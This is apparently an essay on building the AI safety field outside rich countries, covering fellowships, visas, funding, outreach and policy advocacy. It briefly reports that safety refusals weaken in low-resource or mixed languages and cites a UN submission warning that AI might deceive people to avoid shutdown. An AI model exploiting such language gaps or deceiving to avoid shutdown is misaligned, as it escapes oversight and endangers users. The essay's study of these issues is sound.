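Both camps agree that AI models should behave safely in every language their users speak, but at present they don't. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee, 2026) collects experiments showing that protections weaken sharply in languages with little training data, such as Bengali and Swahili, and when people mix languages in one sentence, as many Indians do every day. Corrections made in English often don't carry over to other languages. Models that pass standard tests for toxic language can still produce answers that local readers find insulting.

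This matters for fairness because a Bengali speaker gets a worse and more dangerous product than an English speaker. It also matters for preventing catastrophe, because a model's refusal to help with a weapon is only as reliable as its refusal in its weakest language. People with either concern can therefore want the same experiment, even if they disagree completely about extinction.

The work also suits researchers outside rich countries. It needs native speakers, who can tell whether an answer is harmful in context, and Banerjee and colleagues describe repairs that adjust only a small part of a model, so a university with few chips could make them. The Brazilian researcher saw MiJaBench, the test built in Goiás, as an example of *antropofagia*, the 1920s Brazilian modernists' idea of devouring foreign culture and making something of one's own from it. The test used a method from American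 and British laboratories and produced a finding they could use.

A group could spend years on this without discussing loss of control. An organiser who hopes it will lead people to that topic should say so openly. Given the complaints about hidden agendas, recruits who discover the real aim later are likely to be angry.

### Does optimism about AI get in the way?

People in much of Asia and Latin America like AI more than Americans and Europeans do, which could make warnings unwelcome. Stanford HAI's 2026 index uses Ipsos's annual survey, which covered 23,216 adults in 30 countries in March and April 2025. Across those countries, 59% said that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55% a year earlier, and 52% said that the products made them nervous.

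Southeast Asians were among the most hopeful, and more than 80% of people in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore expected AI to change their lives profoundly within five years. People in China and Indonesia were the most excited. Over 60% of people in Nigeria, India and Mexico thought AI would create more jobs than it destroyed, while about two-thirds of Americans and Canadians expected the reverse. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) found the same regional divide a year later. Overall, excitement and nervousness were almost equally common, and the same person often felt both.

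Survey results on attitudes to AI depend on how the questions are worded. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, a 2025 survey of 25 countries, found more people concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. Ipsos lets people say they are both excited and nervous, and it asks about AI products and services, which sound more useful than "AI" in general.

None of these polls asked about extinction, and no one seems to have compared national optimism with the number of people who apply for safety training. The available examples don't suggest that optimism is much of an obstacle. Safety research has grown quickly in China, where excitement was among the highest in the Ipsos survey, and AI researchers educated in Asia were more worried about extinction but also more hopeful.

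Optimism may even help at first, because a student who expects AI to change everything already accepts half of the argument for worrying about it, unlike one who thinks it is all hype. Trust in government could be the larger problem, because people who believe the authorities have a danger under control have less reason to work on it themselves. Some 81% of Singaporeans and 76% of Indonesians trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with 31% of Americans.

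National attitudes to AI also change quickly. In India, the share of people who said AI makes them nervous rose by 14 percentage points in a single year, the largest increase in any country surveyed, while the share who said it excites them rose by 2 points. A talk there planned around the 2024 figures would have misjudged its audience.

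## Money, visas, mentors and jobs

A computer science graduate in Nairobi or Buenos Aires who accepts the arguments about AI existential risk and finishes a local course still needs a research fellowship, perhaps a visa, enough money to live on and eventually a job. Nobody seems to have tracked a group of such people through these steps, so it is hard to say where most of them give up. However, the terms of the main programmes show where they are likely to give up.

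### Getting a fellowship

MATS, the best-known fellowship, is generous to the people it accepts. According to its *Frequently asked questions*, fellows in the round that starts in January 2027 will get $1,600 a week for 12 weeks, plus travel, housing, and lunch and dinner on weekdays. They normally work full-time in Berkeley or London. Applicants can come from any country and don't need experience in AI safety.

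MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* counts 2,210 completed applications for summer 2026. About 600 applicants reached the stage of choosing mentors, and about 120, or just over 5% of all applicants, received offers. Applications have nearly doubled since the earliest of the five rounds in that count, so most of the twentyfold rise that Transformer reported must have come earlier, unless the two counts measure different things.

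For its track in experimental research, MATS scored applicants with a formula that may work against people from cities with no safety researchers:

score = 0.50 × relevance × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Relevance is 1 for an applicant whose experience directly matches the projects they want to join, 0.85 for adjacent experience and 0.6 for distant experience. Someone who scores 9 out of 10 on everything gets a total of 9 with direct experience but only 7.2 with distant experience, the same total as someone with direct experience who scores 7.2 on everything. This is a reasonable way to find people who can produce something in 12 weeks, but a student in Nairobi has had fewer chances to get direct experience than one in Berkeley.

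References could be another difficulty. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) describes applying to several programmes with references from the manager of an internship spent looking for weaknesses in AI systems and from a professor with whom yeedrag had written a paper in the first year of university. Many able students have no referees like these.

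MATS also forbids applicants from using a language model to write any part of the application unless a form allows it. The rule makes sense, but it prevents strong programmers with weak English from getting that help with their writing.

It is unclear how many MATS fellows come from poorer countries. *Applying to MATS* puts the international share at roughly half but does not break it down by country, so most of these fellows could be from rich countries such as Canada and Germany. MATS has analysed its applicants by gender and race, and it must know where its fellows live because it pays for their travel, so it could probably publish a table by country easily.

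Constellation's Astra Fellowship in Berkeley pays even more, at $8,400 a month plus up to $15,000 a month for computing. It considers remote fellows only in rare cases, and its London base is for people who already live in the UK. In London, Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* offers a stipend of £6,000 to £8,000. LASR Labs pays £15,000 for 13 weeks, according to Larkin (2026), in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*.

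People who can't move can apply to two large online programmes, SPAR and AI Safety Camp. SPAR matches beginners with mentors for three months, and *SPAR Spring 2026* advertised more than 130 projects. SPAR's *Mentor* describes the work as voluntary and puts it at 5 to 20 hours a week. AI Safety Camp also lasts three months and puts participants into teams. When it was recruiting project leaders for 2026, it had no money for stipends, and *Invitation to lead a project at AI Safety Camp* said that any money it found later would go only to people living in low-income countries.

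In the table, a dash means that the organisers don't appear to publish the figure.

| Programme | Place | Pay | Acceptance rate | Participants' countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | Berkeley or London, remote case by case | $19,200 for 12 weeks, plus housing and travel | About 5% | About half "international", no list |
| Astra | Berkeley, remote rarely | $8,400 a month for five months | – | – |
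| Pivotal | London | £6,000 to £8,000 for nine weeks, plus help with housing and travel | – | – |
| LASR Labs | London | £15,000 for 13 weeks, plus food and travel support | – | – |
| Cooperative AI Research Fellowship | Cape Town | Stipend for three months | About 1% | South Africa, Sudan, China, India, Brazil, Singapore, United States, Switzerland |
| SPAR | Online | None | – | – |
| AI Safety Camp | Online | None guaranteed in 2026 | – | – |

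Larkin cites estimated acceptance rates of 3 to 10% for selective full-time programmes and closer to 20% for part-time remote ones. The Anthropic Fellows Program, run by a leading AI company, accepts about 1.6% of applicants.

AI Safety Camp's stipend budget gives a rough idea of where its participants live. Manifund's *11th edition of AI Safety Camp* lists the stipends for the camp's tenth edition as up to $28,000 for team members in low-income countries and up to $78,000 for all other team members, at $1,000 each. About a quarter of the team members in line for a stipend therefore lived in low-income countries. The share among all participants was probably lower, because the camp offered stipends only to people who said the money would help, and people in rich countries are less likely to need it.

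Travel can make even a free course expensive. The camps described in *ML4Good Summer 2026 Bootcamps* provide teaching, meals and accommodation, but participants pay for their own travel, with some help for people in need who live in the camp's target region. All the announced camps were in Britain and France, so the flight could cost a student in Nairobi more than a month's pay.

### Getting a visa

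Most foreign fellows enter the United States on a J-1 visa, which is for exchange visitors. MATS and Constellation help with it. Applicants have to convince a consular officer that they intend to go home afterwards, which can be hard for young people with no property or job to return to. Depending on their country, field and funding, some J-1 visitors must also spend two years at home before they can take up most American jobs.

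MATS sometimes lets an exceptionally strong fellow work half-time, but not one who needs a J-1 visa to come to Berkeley. A Kenyan who has to keep a part-time job could take part only remotely or from Britain.

London is a limited alternative for applicants who have trouble getting an American visa. MATS tells them it can probably support them from its London office, but it doesn't provide visa support there. A German in this position would still have to arrange permission to work on research in Britain, and the option helps a Kenyan even less. Larkin's list includes two British programmes that pay visa costs, the ARENA bootcamp and ERA, a ten-week fellowship in Cambridge, but applicants must still be eligible for the visa.

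Britain's Skilled Worker visa requires a job offer from a licensed employer that pays at least a set salary, so it suits new hires better than fellows. The Global Talent visa doesn't require a job offer, but applicants must show that they are, or are likely to become, leaders in their field, which few people can do after one hackathon and a workshop paper. Recent graduates of certain foreign universities can apply for a High Potential Individual visa, but the government draws its list from international rankings, where African and Latin American universities rarely appear near the top.

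The usual work visa for the United States is the H-1B, for skilled workers whose employer petitions for them. In September 2025 President Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 for certain new petitions, and the State Department's *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* limits the order to those filed after 21 September. The fee mainly affected people applying through a consulate abroad, according to the National Law Review's *$100,000 H-1B Fee on Hold While Government's Appeal Proceeds* (2026). An organisation in Berkeley could therefore hire a foreign student who had just graduated from an American university more cheaply than an equally good engineer in Buenos Aires.

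Twenty states challenged the fee, and a federal judge struck it down in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas* (2026). The ruling didn't take full effect until 24 July, when an appeals court ended a pause that had let the government keep charging the fee for several weeks, according to the University of Michigan International Center's *$100,000 H-1B Fee Invalidated* (2026).

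In August the Department of Homeland Security proposed a new fee of $103,265 for certain H-1B petitions (*Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions*, 2026). In September Trump renewed his original order while the courts were still blocking its fee, and added further restrictions on hiring skilled foreigners (Anderson, *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders*, 2026). At that point employers didn't have to pay, but they couldn't be sure this would last.

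The proposed fee would affect different people from the original one, because it would apply to every petition that counts towards the annual cap on H-1B visas, including those for graduates of American universities. Universities and many non-profit research organisations are exempt from the cap, so Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley would probably not pay, while an AI company would. The company could afford the fee much more easily than a small charity that didn't qualify for the exemption. Technical organisations on McAleese's list have about nine staff on average, and $100,000 would pay for nearly five fellows in Cape Town.

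No safety organisation seems to have published how many people it failed to hire because of the fee, or how many fellows couldn't get a visa. The fee never applied to fellows on J-1 visas, but it affects them indirectly, because a fellowship in Berkeley is worth less if their mentor can't afford to hire them afterwards. AI Safety South Africa decided to build a fellowship in Cape Town partly because visas are easier to get there, which is the clearest example of a programme planning around the problem.

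### Living on short grants

A MATS fellow earns $19,200 in 12 weeks, as much as someone on $1,600 a month earns in a year. A single person with savings might reasonably prefer the fellowship. Someone who pays a brother's school fees has to consider that, if no job follows, the money must last another nine months and the old job may be gone.

MATS extends fellowships by 6 to 12 months for about 80% of the fellows who apply. But applicants need a mentor's endorsement and learn the outcome only after they have left home, so an engineer in Lagos can't count on an extension when deciding whether to resign.

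The Condor Camp organiser who described the funding crisis after FTX collapsed also thought that young people in poorer countries often feel they will get very few chances to succeed, so they can't interrupt a career to try a new one. The organiser felt this too. Even if every grant arrived on time, this feeling would lead the people with the most to lose to turn down offers that richer applicants accept.

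Unpaid programmes exclude people less obviously. A SPAR project at 20 hours a week for three months takes about 260 hours, which many people can fit around a degree but not around a full-time job and a long commute. A $1,000 stipend from AI Safety Camp would buy a lot in many low-income countries, but the camp has trouble raising money. Ellen's January 2026 appeal, *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*, sought $90,000 and had raised nothing on the site hosting it with 41 days left. A donor had promised to match contributions, and AI Safety Camp planned to spend part of the matching money on stipends in low-income countries. The camp advertised another round in November.

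Longer contracts would help more than larger stipends. According to Larkin, the new MATS Residency pays $155,000 to $285,000 a year for 6 to 24 months, with visa support. It takes at most 30 people a year and expects them to already have a serious research agenda, so it is little use to beginners. A two-year post at a local university on a tenth of that salary might persuade more people in Nairobi to leave a secure job.

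### Where the money comes from

The Brazilian researcher who surveyed AI safety in Latin America estimated that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) has spent roughly $800,000 on the field there. That is probably too low, because the funder's two grants to Condor Camp come to about $954,000, and the $77,000 for the scholarship in Buenos Aires brings the total to about $1.03 million. Condor Camp may have used some of its grant money for work in South Africa and Singapore, which could explain the difference. Either figure is far less than the $205 million the funder has spent on AI since January 2024.

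Two effective altruism organisations and Manifund, a website where donors fund individual projects, have supported smaller community programmes in the region. A Latin American development bank and Amazon's cloud business have put larger sums into LatamGPT, the regional language model, but that money was not for safety research.

With so few donors, a programme can close because one changes its priorities. FTX's collapse led to the cancellation of outreach across Latin America's effective altruism groups. Dependence on foreign money also makes local institutions wary, as the Brazilian researcher noted. A university that doesn't want to look like a branch of an American foundation may refuse to host a programme, which then has no local budget and depends even more on the foundation.

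Domestic funding would best address doubts about whose agenda a group serves. Until national science councils provide some, foreign donors could fund a university department that has its own hiring committee and let the department choose the research questions. The donors would then have less control over whether the work concerned severe risks. For example, a department in São Paulo might spend the money on studying bias in medical software, which would be useful but not what the donor meant to fund.

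New funding focuses on countries outside the United States and China, but mainly rich ones. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offered about $10 million for proposals, due by 23 October 2026, on how such countries could help make advanced AI safe. It names ten countries as examples, including Britain, France, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, as well as the European Union. None is in Africa or Latin America, though the foundation is open to other suggestions.

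Most of the grants will be between $100,000 and $2 million, so even a small one would exceed the grant for the Buenos Aires scholarship. The first application should take less than an hour, and the foundation promises a final decision within eight weeks, which would suit organisers who can't wait half a year. People who applied on the last day should hear by 18 December.

### Supervisors, chips and models

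MATS fellows can expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, more frequent messages, and usually a weekly meeting with a research manager who helps when a project gets stuck. In cities with no senior alignment researchers, a student might have a good machine learning supervisor who can spot a badly designed experiment but doesn't know which safety questions other people have already answered. A remote mentor can supply that knowledge in an hour a week, but will find it harder to notice that a student has been stuck for a month without saying so.

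The programmes also differ widely in how much they provide for computing. MATS gives each fellow a computing budget of $24,000 for 12 weeks, and Astra gives up to $75,000 over five months. AI Safety Camp planned to give each project up to $1,000 for tools and computing combined. If a powerful chip costs $2.50 an hour to rent, $1,000 pays for 400 hours, or about 17 days of continuous use. That is enough to study the inner workings of a small model, or to test how a larger one responds to hostile prompts, but not to train a large model.

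Much alignment research needs no more than this, and strong models that anyone can download have made it easier to do from anywhere. Some questions, such as how a model changed during training or what an unreleased model can do, still require access that companies don't give outsiders. Outsiders usually need a partner at the company to study these, and researchers in California are more likely than those in Buenos Aires to know someone who works there.

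The greatest shortage is of employers. McAleese's list has none clearly based in Africa or Latin America, and the 2026 survey found no Latin American government running an AI safety institute. Brazil announced plans for an institute focused on environmental uses of AI. Two Brazilian think tanks have proposed another with a broader remit, but it has no legal mandate or budget. According to the survey, Kenya is the only country in the Global South that belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes. Graduates there might eventually find government jobs testing models, but belonging to the network does not itself create those jobs.

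### Moving abroad

For someone who gets the visa, moving to Berkeley or London is the quickest way into the field. MATS says about 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in the field. Many would have found such jobs anyway, since MATS chooses people who already look promising, but alumni say the programme helped them.

In a 2025 survey, MATS asked alumni how the program had helped them. Thirty-two mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. The alumni who answered were probably more successful than average, but three of the four most common answers concern how other people find or judge a candidate. Someone who learns the same skills alone in Nairobi doesn't get those benefits.

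Constellation makes the same assumption about personal contact in its *Visiting Fellowship*, a programme for people already working in AI safety. Visitors must be in its Berkeley office about three days a week and can't take part remotely. The fellowship pays no stipend, so a visitor needs an employer or savings.

People who emigrate may also help their families by sending home money from an American salary. But the city they leave loses the people best able to teach the next group of students. Some return, but a hub can't rely on that, and most of the Chinese researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang traced in America had stayed there.

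Emigration can sometimes add to a country's talent. The hope of a job abroad can persuade more students to train, and some of them end up staying. Emigrants can also recommend students from their old university, supervise them online or come back to teach each summer. This help depends on emigrants keeping in touch, and no programme seems to have measured how many do.

### Working remotely

A remote job with a foreign group doesn't require a visa and can pay far more than a local one. MATS decides on remote fellows case by case, mostly based on the mentor's preference, and *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* listed remote work alongside Berkeley and London. Fellows can also do their extension remotely if their mentor agrees. A Kenyan could spend three months in Berkeley, meet people important to their career, and continue the work from home.

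Time zones make some partnerships easier than others. Nairobi is only two or three hours ahead of London but ten or eleven ahead of Berkeley, so a 9 a.m. call in California is at 7 or 8 p.m. in Kenya. Buenos Aires is close enough to both London and Berkeley that a call with either can fall in the afternoon for everyone.

Remote workers miss the conversations where people hear about jobs and unfinished ideas. An employer may treat them as contractors, who usually get no pension or sick pay and can lose their income at short notice. They may also have to work out unfamiliar tax rules, as MATS warns its fellows.

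When someone with experience works remotely for a foreign employer instead of emigrating, their home city keeps them, but it gains little if they spend all day on calls with London. The employer could pay for them to teach locally for half a day a week. Four hours a week would come to about 200 hours a year, enough to supervise several student projects.

### Building something at home

A local institution could offer jobs to people who can't leave and supervisors to those who come after them, which neither emigration nor remote work does. It could also choose subjects where local knowledge matters. The Brazilian researcher points out that Spanish has no safety test as large as Brazil's MiJaBench. A group in Buenos Aires could extend MiJaBench to Spanish with modest computing power and no visas.

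However, someone has to build the institution before it can offer any of this. The founders spend their most productive years applying for grants and booking rooms, with no senior colleague to learn from. Latin America's two best-known programmes have already closed. A university post is more durable, but a dean is unlikely to create one in a subject with no local track record, and nobody can build that record without a post.

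One LessWrong writer who has advised people outside the United States for several years recommends two kinds of work that depend less on living near an AI company. The first is technical governance research, which studies technical questions raised by AI rules, such as how inspectors could check that a data centre isn't training a forbidden model. People can do much of this research almost anywhere, and the answers would be useful under many different laws. MIRI's technical governance team ran a fellowship in 2026 that people could join remotely.

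The writer's second suggestion is to change national policy. A country could be the first to endorse a treaty against building superintelligence, or it could ban developing the most advanced systems while allowing everyday uses of AI. A country where no company builds such systems would give up little by banning them. The writer concedes that Brazil can't regulate the American AI industry, but thinks that national positions still influence international negotiations.

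As evidence, the writer describes a role-playing exercise in which teams represented the United States, China and the European Union. For most of the game, the American and Chinese teams sabotaged each other, and companies largely ignored European policies. Near the end, the European team announced a treaty to halt the race to superintelligence, and the other two signed. One game played by conference guests is very weak evidence of how real governments would act, as the writer partly acknowledges. The European Union also has far more influence than Kenya or Argentina.

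The better reason to consider policy work is that jobs already exist and AI bills have gaps to fill. A ministry in Nairobi pays Kenyans to work in Kenya, where local knowledge is an advantage. In Latin America, the 2026 survey found that AI bills followed the European Union's law closely but left out its rules for the most powerful models, and none mentioned loss of control. Brazil's bill came closest, with provisions on systemic risk and reporting serious incidents. Someone who understood both the technology and the legislature could improve such a bill.

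Newcomers could also do harm by lobbying for a treaty they can't explain, which is why the Condor Camp organiser wanted people to build a track record before approaching officials. The advice does little for a student who is good at experiments on neural networks but would make a mediocre civil servant.

How soon advanced AI arrives affects the choice between leaving and staying. Suppose a researcher would produce two useful papers a year in London but only one in Nairobi, where they would also train a colleague every two years. Each colleague, once trained, would produce one paper a year. After four years, the total would be eight papers in London and six in Nairobi. After six years both totals would be twelve, and from then on the Nairobi group would be ahead.

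Astralis Foundation expects AI to be able to automate AI research within a decade, and perhaps much sooner. If dangerous systems are three years away, most people who can get a post in London should probably take it. If they are ten or more years away, building a group at home looks better, but only if the trainees can find paid work there. If they all leave for London once trained, research output in Nairobi will stay at one paper a year.

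## Whether more outreach is worth its costs

Money spent introducing students in Nairobi or Hanoi to AI existential risk could instead pay for a mentor, a research post or a year of meetings with officials. Neither supporters nor sceptics of expansion have much data. Supporters think outreach is still worth the money, especially in countries where few people have tried it. Sceptics doubt that it adds many researchers and worry about its side effects.

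### People not yet reached

Asya Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (2026) sets out the usual argument for field-building, which is that someone who persuades one equally able friend to join the field adds a second career's worth of research for a few months' effort. Bergal works at Coefficient Giving, on the team that funds such projects and that gave away more than $150 million in 2025.

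The evidence is a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Asked for the four biggest influences on their careers, 60% named at least one programme or organisation that the survey team was funding, and a quarter named a university group. If groups matter that much, the field is probably losing potential researchers at universities without one. But the survey left out students who attended the same groups and then did something else, so it can't show how often the groups lead students into the field.

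One of Bergal's examples is Ryan Kidd, who helped run an effective altruism group at the University of Queensland in Australia while doing a physics doctorate. He took an online AI safety course and joined the pilot of MATS, which he now helps lead. Kidd had also read LessWrong at school, so the local group may have sped up a move into AI safety that was already likely.

Reaching people is cheap. One online introductory course in 2022 had 342 participants and cost £440 per participant, or about £150,000 in total. An evaluation found that 105 participants began working on AI safety afterwards, 20 of them probably because of the course, which comes to about £7,500 for each additional person. The Bogotá hackathon cost $104 per attendee and would match this if about one attendee in a hundred entered the field because of it. Neither figure includes later training, and one fellowship in Cape Town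 costs about $20,500.

Local organisers can also do things that visitors can't, such as explain an unfamiliar term in the audience's own language or identify the dean who can approve a course. Government jobs often require citizenship, so a ministry in Jakarta that wants an adviser on AI risk will probably have to find an Indonesian.

### Influence on governments

Outreach that produces few researchers could still be worthwhile if it helped governments negotiate an international agreement on AI. Abungu and colleagues made this case in 2023 for India, Singapore and coalitions of poorer countries. Some of their reasons are technical. Local law would apply if a company trained a dangerous system in an Indian data centre or hired people in India to rate a model's answers during training, or if a developer in Singapore adapted a freely available model into something riskier. Adapting models has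 become a more serious concern since 2023 because the free ones are much better, but the need for human raters could shrink as training methods change.

Their other reasons come from the history of treaties. The Non-Aligned Movement pressed nuclear-armed states for a fairer review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries, persuaded the UN's trade and development body to make decisions by consensus. In climate talks, developing countries secured the principle that a country's obligations should reflect its wealth and past emissions.

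These cases show that poorer countries can change the terms of an agreement. They are weaker evidence that these countries can make powerful states give something up, since the nuclear powers still have their weapons. A coalition might also use its influence to resist safety rules. India and others argued that cutting emissions would slow their growth, and Abungu and colleagues consider what would happen if poorer countries came to see highly capable AI as essential to development. That is a good reason to talk to Indian officials before negotiations begin, though some will still put growth first.

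Another argument for outreach is that few people try it. Someone who has drafted AI policy recommendations for Chile, Lesotho, Malaysia and other governments thinks one well-argued submission can change how a ministry sees a risk. This is plausible where officials receive few submissions, but it is one participant's judgement.

### Which talent is scarce

The Centre for Effective Altruism surveyed leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and existential risk who attended its Summit on Existential Security in February 2026. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%.

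Attendees broadly agreed that a shortage of talent, not funding, most limited what the AI safety field could do. The organisers inferred this from memos that attendees had shared, not from a survey question, so there is no figure for how many agreed. The guest list also favoured one set of views. A critic guessed that it represented perhaps 30% of thinking on the subject, and an organiser accepted that guests were chosen partly for their beliefs.

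The talent needed may be senior people rather than more students. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who described many able juniors and too few senior people to supervise them. Organisations therefore looked for people who could work almost alone, and trusted a reference from a known safety researcher more than credentials, interviews or even publications. One summit respondent thought that recruiting experienced people who could start organisations mattered much more than recruiting juniors.

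More applicants from Lagos might therefore only lengthen the queue. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) cites an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026. That is about twice the number of people McAleese counted in the dedicated field in 2025, though some people complete more than one fellowship.

*Building the field of AI safety* replies that hundreds of people may apply for a job, but only a few have what the employer needs, and those few often get several offers. The second-best candidate can be much weaker than the best, and some posts stay empty. On this view, a larger pool of applicants helps if it contains more exceptional people, even if most are rejected.

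However, unsuccessful applications waste time. According to *New talent is coming to AI safety*, applicants may together spend thousands of hours on a single vacancy. Advertising widely in a country with few other safety jobs would add to that waste.

Organisers could instead approach a few people directly. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* describes how the organisers of an event called Praxis used competition results to identify the best debaters of the past decade and invited them without an application process. The debaters did some reading, spent two days with people from the field, and then got help with applications. An organiser in India could use machine learning conference papers to decide whom to invite. Inviting ten professors might add supervisors as well as researchers, which another introductory course for undergraduates wouldn't do for years.

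Outreach also takes organisers' time, which is scarce. A former student organiser regrets many of the hours spent starting a university AI safety club and thinks building research skills would have done more good. In a city with only two people able to do alignment research, asking both to run events could delay the city's first alignment paper.

### People who would have come anyway

The Condor Camp organiser who described the three phases of field-building acknowledged that the most talented recruits might have found opportunities abroad without any local programme. *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety* is by someone who did so while living in South Africa. This person applied to every open fellowship and got several rejections before MATS made an offer, then resigned, gave up a flat and left the country within about six weeks.

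This shows that a determined person can enter the field from Africa, but not how many others never heard of it or couldn't risk giving up a job. Agarwal and Gaule's study of olympiad contestants is better evidence on that point, because it found that people with the same score were less likely to become mathematicians if they came from poorer countries.

Surveys of participants partly support the sceptics. In 2024, MATS found that 30% of responding alumni would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters points out that people this motivated are the most likely to have reached the field on their own. According to the online course's own evaluation, 85 of the 105 people who went on to AI safety work were already interested in such careers.

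Even so, a programme can be useful if it gets them there sooner. Among the MATS alumni, 10% said the programme had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% said by one to six months. These figures are the alumni's own guesses, and only 46% of those surveyed replied.

Outreach probably has more effect on who enters the field in places where students don't hear about AI risk in other ways. A student in Antananarivo who misses a talk is much less likely than one at Berkeley to hear the same argument from a flatmate, though students there also face greater obstacles later.

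### Recruits who make AI more capable

Someone who learns machine learning to make AI safer can use the same skills to make it more powerful. The Condor Camp organiser had met people from poorer countries who accepted the arguments, went abroad for safety fellowships and ended up in capabilities research at AI companies. The organiser did not say how many there were, but the cases led them to consider whether the whole effort might do more harm than good.

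The available counts suggest that few fellows at established programmes go on to capabilities work. Of the 72 alumni in the MATS survey, one (1.4%) described their work as capabilities research. MATS later listed three such alumni, two of whom worked on the initial training of Anthropic's models. In the analysis of roughly 650 fellowship alumni, an estimated 4.5% worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams, while around 80% had stayed in AI safety. If all of the 4.5% were doing harm, each would have to do about 18 times as much harm as a safety researcher does good to cancel out the work of the 80% (80 ÷ 4.5).

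That calculation doesn't settle whether more outreach is worthwhile, because both sources rely on people who replied or had public profiles, and neither follows those who attended a talk and then took an ordinary AI job. People also disagree about which work counts as safety. For example, training a model to follow instructions makes it better behaved but also easier to sell.

Averages can also understate how much a few people matter. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), an essay by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, discusses Richard Ngo's argument that raising awareness without concrete proposals can feed an AI race. The example is OpenAI, which people worried about AI helped to found. The essay replies that advocates now have specific rules to ask for. Organisers could reduce the risk by telling students plainly which jobs they hope the students will take,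 and why some safety researchers would refuse others.

### Bad impressions and national ambitions

A clumsy first meeting could leave an official or professor with a lasting low opinion of the field. The evidence for this is mostly second-hand reports by Condor Camp's organiser of warnings from professors after FTX collapsed. The organiser circulated a memo at the time arguing for slower expansion worldwide. Nobody seems to have documented a government that turned against AI safety because of an amateurish group, although such a failure would be hard to spot.

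In some places the impression is already poor. According to the CeSIA essay, the American policy writer Dean Ball left the 2026 Delhi summit thinking that global policy circles considered it impolite to talk about very powerful AI. Many people there saw "AGI" as an American imperialist idea. Yet Ball changed some minds in Delhi with a report he had brought. The essay concludes that the field needs advocates who are independent of American AI companies. A well-prepared Indian researcher would meet that need better than most visitors from Berkeley.

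Warnings can also convince a government that AI is powerful and that it must have its own. After Anthropic's Mythos model drew attention to AI's hacking abilities, CeSIA's head saw a strong push for technological sovereignty in the European Union and thought safety had become a lower priority. This is one person's impression from meetings, and the reaction was to a new model and would have happened without any outreach.

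Companies already regularly tell ministers that AI will transform their economies, so safety advocates probably add little to governments' desire to catch up with the leading AI developers. They could add more if they presented safety research mainly as a way to catch up. It would be safer to ask governments for measures that don't require building a powerful model, such as testing foreign AI systems before their hospitals buy them.

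### Political will and the audience for outreach

CeSIA's head argues in an essay that outreach should aim at people with power, and estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk from AI. Companies and governments already know of useful precautions, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, but don't apply them consistently. CeSIA's head attributes this to a lack of political will.

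The author runs an organisation that does this kind of advocacy and says readers should discount the argument for that reason. The supporting count comes from CeSIA's search for exact words in 1,534 written submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI governance.

| Subject or term | Submissions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "Cyber" | 518 | 34% |
| Biological risk | 32 | 2% |
| "Superintelligence" | 15 | 1% |
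| "Artificial general intelligence" | 15 | 1% |
| "Takeover" | 1 | 0.1% |

A submission can warn about losing control of AI without using the word "takeover". One reader used a language model to search for the idea instead and found it in 108 submissions (7%), including one from the African Union that warned AI systems might deceive people to avoid being shut down. CeSIA's head accepted that the keyword was too narrow, but found only about nine submissions that discussed extinction, permanent disempowerment or uncontrollable superintelligence. By either count, the subject is uncommon at the UN, though far less so than one mention in 1,534 submissions suggests.

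The summit survey fits the call for more advocacy. It asked 58 attendees to choose up to three areas that most needed extra resources. Advocacy and policy came near the top, while technical safety research ranked tenth of 14, with votes from 15% of attendees. American AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate, and CeSIA's head would like at least as many advocates as researchers.

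If this is right, organisers outside the United States and Britain should spend less time on computer science undergraduates and more on ministerial advisers, diplomats, journalists and the lawyers who draft AI bills. One conversation won't be enough. The essay cites a study in which ten-minute doorstep conversations, one of the best-tested methods of persuasion, shifted attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations. Officials may need to hear the same point from several people they trust over several years. Residents can earn that trust and repeat the point more easily than a speaker who flies in for a summit.

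Outreach in Canada has had encouraging results. Samuel Buteau, the only person working there for the campaign group ControlAI, persuaded members of parliament from several parties to sign a public statement, and parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed. But the hearings may not lead to legislation, and the example may not apply elsewhere because Canada has unusually prominent AI scientists to call as witnesses.

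Researchers would still have a part in this, because an official who hears a warning from a campaigner will probably ask a respected professor whether it is true, and a professor who has never thought about it may say no. Of the 97 meetings that senior European Commission officials held on AI in 2023, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and only one with academics. A few well-informed scientists willing to visit Brussels, Brasília or New Delhi could make a noticeable difference.

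A focus on power could also count against working in smaller countries. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the essay discusses, depends on an agreement between the United States and China by 2029. A donor choosing where to send one experienced lobbyist might reasonably pick Washington. But a Kenyan lawyer who can't easily lobby Congress can still influence Kenya's position in negotiations.

More advocacy also won't solve the technical problem of AI alignment. One reader of the essay doubted that existing precautions would be enough, and its author agreed that nobody knows how to align a superintelligent system. Governments willing to act would still need researchers to tell them what to require.

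### If powerful AI is a few years away

The median summit respondent gave an even chance that by 2033 AI could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Several would have given earlier dates for desk work alone, because they expected robots to take longer. Even one person's forecast can span a wide range. In January 2026 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gave a range of 2027 to 2195 for artificial superintelligence, with a 10% chance on each side.

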